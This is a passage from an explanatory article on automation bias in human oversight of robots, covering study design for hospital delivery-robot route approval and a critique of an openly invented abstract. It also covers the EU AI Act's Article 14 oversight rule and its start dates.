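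Explanations also failed to correct first impressions in a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022), although they made participants more confident. The researchers varied whether the 116 participants saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it.

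The review presents verification, the effort people put into checking a recommendation, as more promising. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. This doesn't prove that checking improved their decisions, because conscientious people may both check more and choose better. In the same experiment, combining several scores into one made people check less without worsening their decisions. Experiments that randomly assign people to cognitive forcing, as Buçinca and colleagues did, are better evidence that making people think first reduces over-reliance.

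These conclusions may not transfer directly to robots. The closest tasks in the review simulate managing uncrewed vehicles, and most of the others concern medical images, recruitment or similar decisions. Romeo and Conti also excluded conference papers, where robotics researchers publish many of their user studies. They treated automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, so the review can't show whether a remedy works better for approving plans or for monitoring them.

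### Videos, simulations and repeated use

How realistic the robot has to be depends on the person's role. A nurse who approves routes at a desk would see a floor plan on a screen in real life too, so a simulation can reproduce most of the task. Simulations are less suitable for studying people who walk behind a robot or share a corridor with it. Far more people followed a faulty robot in a real building than in virtual ones, although obedience to the researchers may explain part of the difference. Videos are weaker still, because viewers can only report what they would do. A study whose title mentions human-robot interaction may have used only videos, so it helps to check the methods for the phrase "participants watched".

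A simulation can at least show whether an effect is worth testing with a physical robot. The designer could then repeat a few of the corridor trials with a robot that starts moving when the nurse taps "accept" and that she has to retrieve if it gets stuck. If over-reliance falls sharply, mistakes probably seemed too inconsequential in the simulation.

Novelty can raise or lower people's reliance on a robot in a single session. People may watch an unfamiliar robot closely because it interests them, or follow it out of curiosity, as some participants in the virtual mazes did. One sign of novelty is an effect that fades during the session, like the early difference between people with and without an explanation in Rosenthal and Carter's experiment. Researchers should report results for the first and second halves of the session separately to show any such change.

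General experience with robots does not remove novelty effects. In *Levels of explanation*, Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024) had 60 students steer a telepresence robot through a mock clinic. They recruited students partly to avoid novelty effects, but although all of them had programmed robots, none had operated one remotely. People can also bring misplaced trust to a study. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that users tend to transfer trust from one AI system to the next, but rarely from one person to another. A nurse's trust in a new delivery robot may therefore come partly from her trust in the scheduling software she used last year.

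A study that lasts weeks allows habits to form but creates other problems. Nurses who dislike the robot may drop out, leaving a group that trusts it more than the original group did. The software may also change during the study. To measure a change in over-reliance, researchers would need to include wrong routes of equal difficulty in the first and last weeks and compare results from the same nurses.

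### Errors that rarely happen

Rare errors are an even bigger problem for studies of real deliveries than for laboratory studies. Suppose a robot is wrong once in 1,000 routes and a nurse approves 50 routes a day. She will see a wrong route about every 20 working days. A study that follows ten nurses for 20 working days will cover 10,000 routes, of which only about ten will be wrong.

Hospital records would not supply the missing information. When a nurse approves a wrong route, the records show it because the robot arrives late or not at all. When she rejects one, the delivery succeeds and nobody may notice that she prevented a failure. Eight failed deliveries could therefore mean that nurses approved eight of eight wrong routes or eight of 80. Determining which would require comparing the rejected routes with an independent record of closures.

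Researchers can instead plant wrong routes in ordinary work and have the software keep the robot in place if a nurse approves one. Planting 50 among the 10,000 routes would give each nurse about five to judge. It would raise the share of wrong routes from 0.1% to about 0.6%, far closer to the rate in real use than the corridor task's 40%. The nurses should agree to this beforehand, although knowing about planted routes may make them more watchful.

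Laboratory studies with frequent errors may underestimate over-reliance on reliable robots. According to an earlier review that Romeo and Conti summarise, users often fail to examine the output of systems they consider highly reliable. But in the robot-arm experiment described earlier, people missed fewer of the better robot's failures, so reliability does not always make people careless. A researcher could test the effect of error frequency by running the corridor task with 40%, 20% and 10% wrong routes in different groups. If over-reliance rose as errors became rarer, it would probably be higher still with 0.1% wrong routes, but results from 10% to 40% could not establish that.

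The first wrong plan is worth analyzing separately because it is the only one participants judge before seeing the robot fail. In the corridor task, every nurse sees it on the fifth trial, after four correct routes. The share of nurses who accept it is a better guide to how people respond to an unexpected error than the average over all eight wrong plans, although four correct routes build much less confidence than four months of correct routes would.

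### Testing the claim that explanations improved trust

The following abstract is invented, but its claim is a common one:

> Sixty students each judged ten routes that a simulated hospital robot proposed, eight right and two wrong. The half who saw explanations reported higher trust (5.6 against 4.9 out of 7, p = 0.03) and agreed with the robot more often (80% against 74%). Explanations improved trust and will make human oversight safer.

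Suppose that the full paper describes a notice board that showed which routes were wrong, so participants could have known. It has no group without the robot and no placebo explanation, so it can't show how many mistakes the robot caused or whether the content of the explanations mattered. The most serious fault is that the abstract combines agreement with right and wrong routes. The same figures could come from opposite effects:

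| | Right routes accepted | Wrong routes accepted | All routes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| With explanations, if they helped students judge | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| With explanations, if they made students less critical | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The explanations make oversight safer in the second row and more dangerous in the third, but the trust ratings could be the same in both. The researchers could tell which happened from their data on which routes each student accepted, but readers can't tell from the published averages.

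The word "improved" is also unjustified. Higher trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before, and a rating of 4.9 out of 7 does not show that it was. If the paper has no preregistered plan, readers should ask how many other ratings the researchers collected, because a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when it is the lowest of several.

The evidence supports the conclusion that students who saw these messages reported more trust in a simulated robot, but not the claim about safer oversight.

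The same questions apply to real data from the study by Kumar and colleagues. Their robot stopped at obstacles and instructed students how to steer around them. It gave either one summary of all the turns at the start, combined steps one at a time, or every movement separately. Students trusted the robot more with either kind of step-by-step instruction than with the summary. They also had fewer collisions, so the benefit appeared in their steering as well as in the questionnaire.

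The researchers describe only correct instructions, and they counted any departure from them as an "incorrect movement". A student who rightly ignored a bad instruction would have received a worse score. The study supports the conclusion that clear, timely instructions help people steer a robot, but it can't show whether such instructions also make people follow a robot when it is wrong.

### The EU rule on human oversight

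European law now refers to automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated at 27 July 2026, gives the AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems so that overseers can remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. These duties apply as appropriate and proportionate.

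The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in employment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for completing the Act's main stages. Whether the rule will cover a particular delivery robot depends on how the law classifies it.

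Awareness may not be enough to change behaviour, since training only partly reduced errors in Skitka's experiment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act's focus on providers because that focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning on the approval screen might satisfy the awareness requirement, but Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Testing this for a delivery robot would mean giving nurses wrong routes and counting how many they approve.
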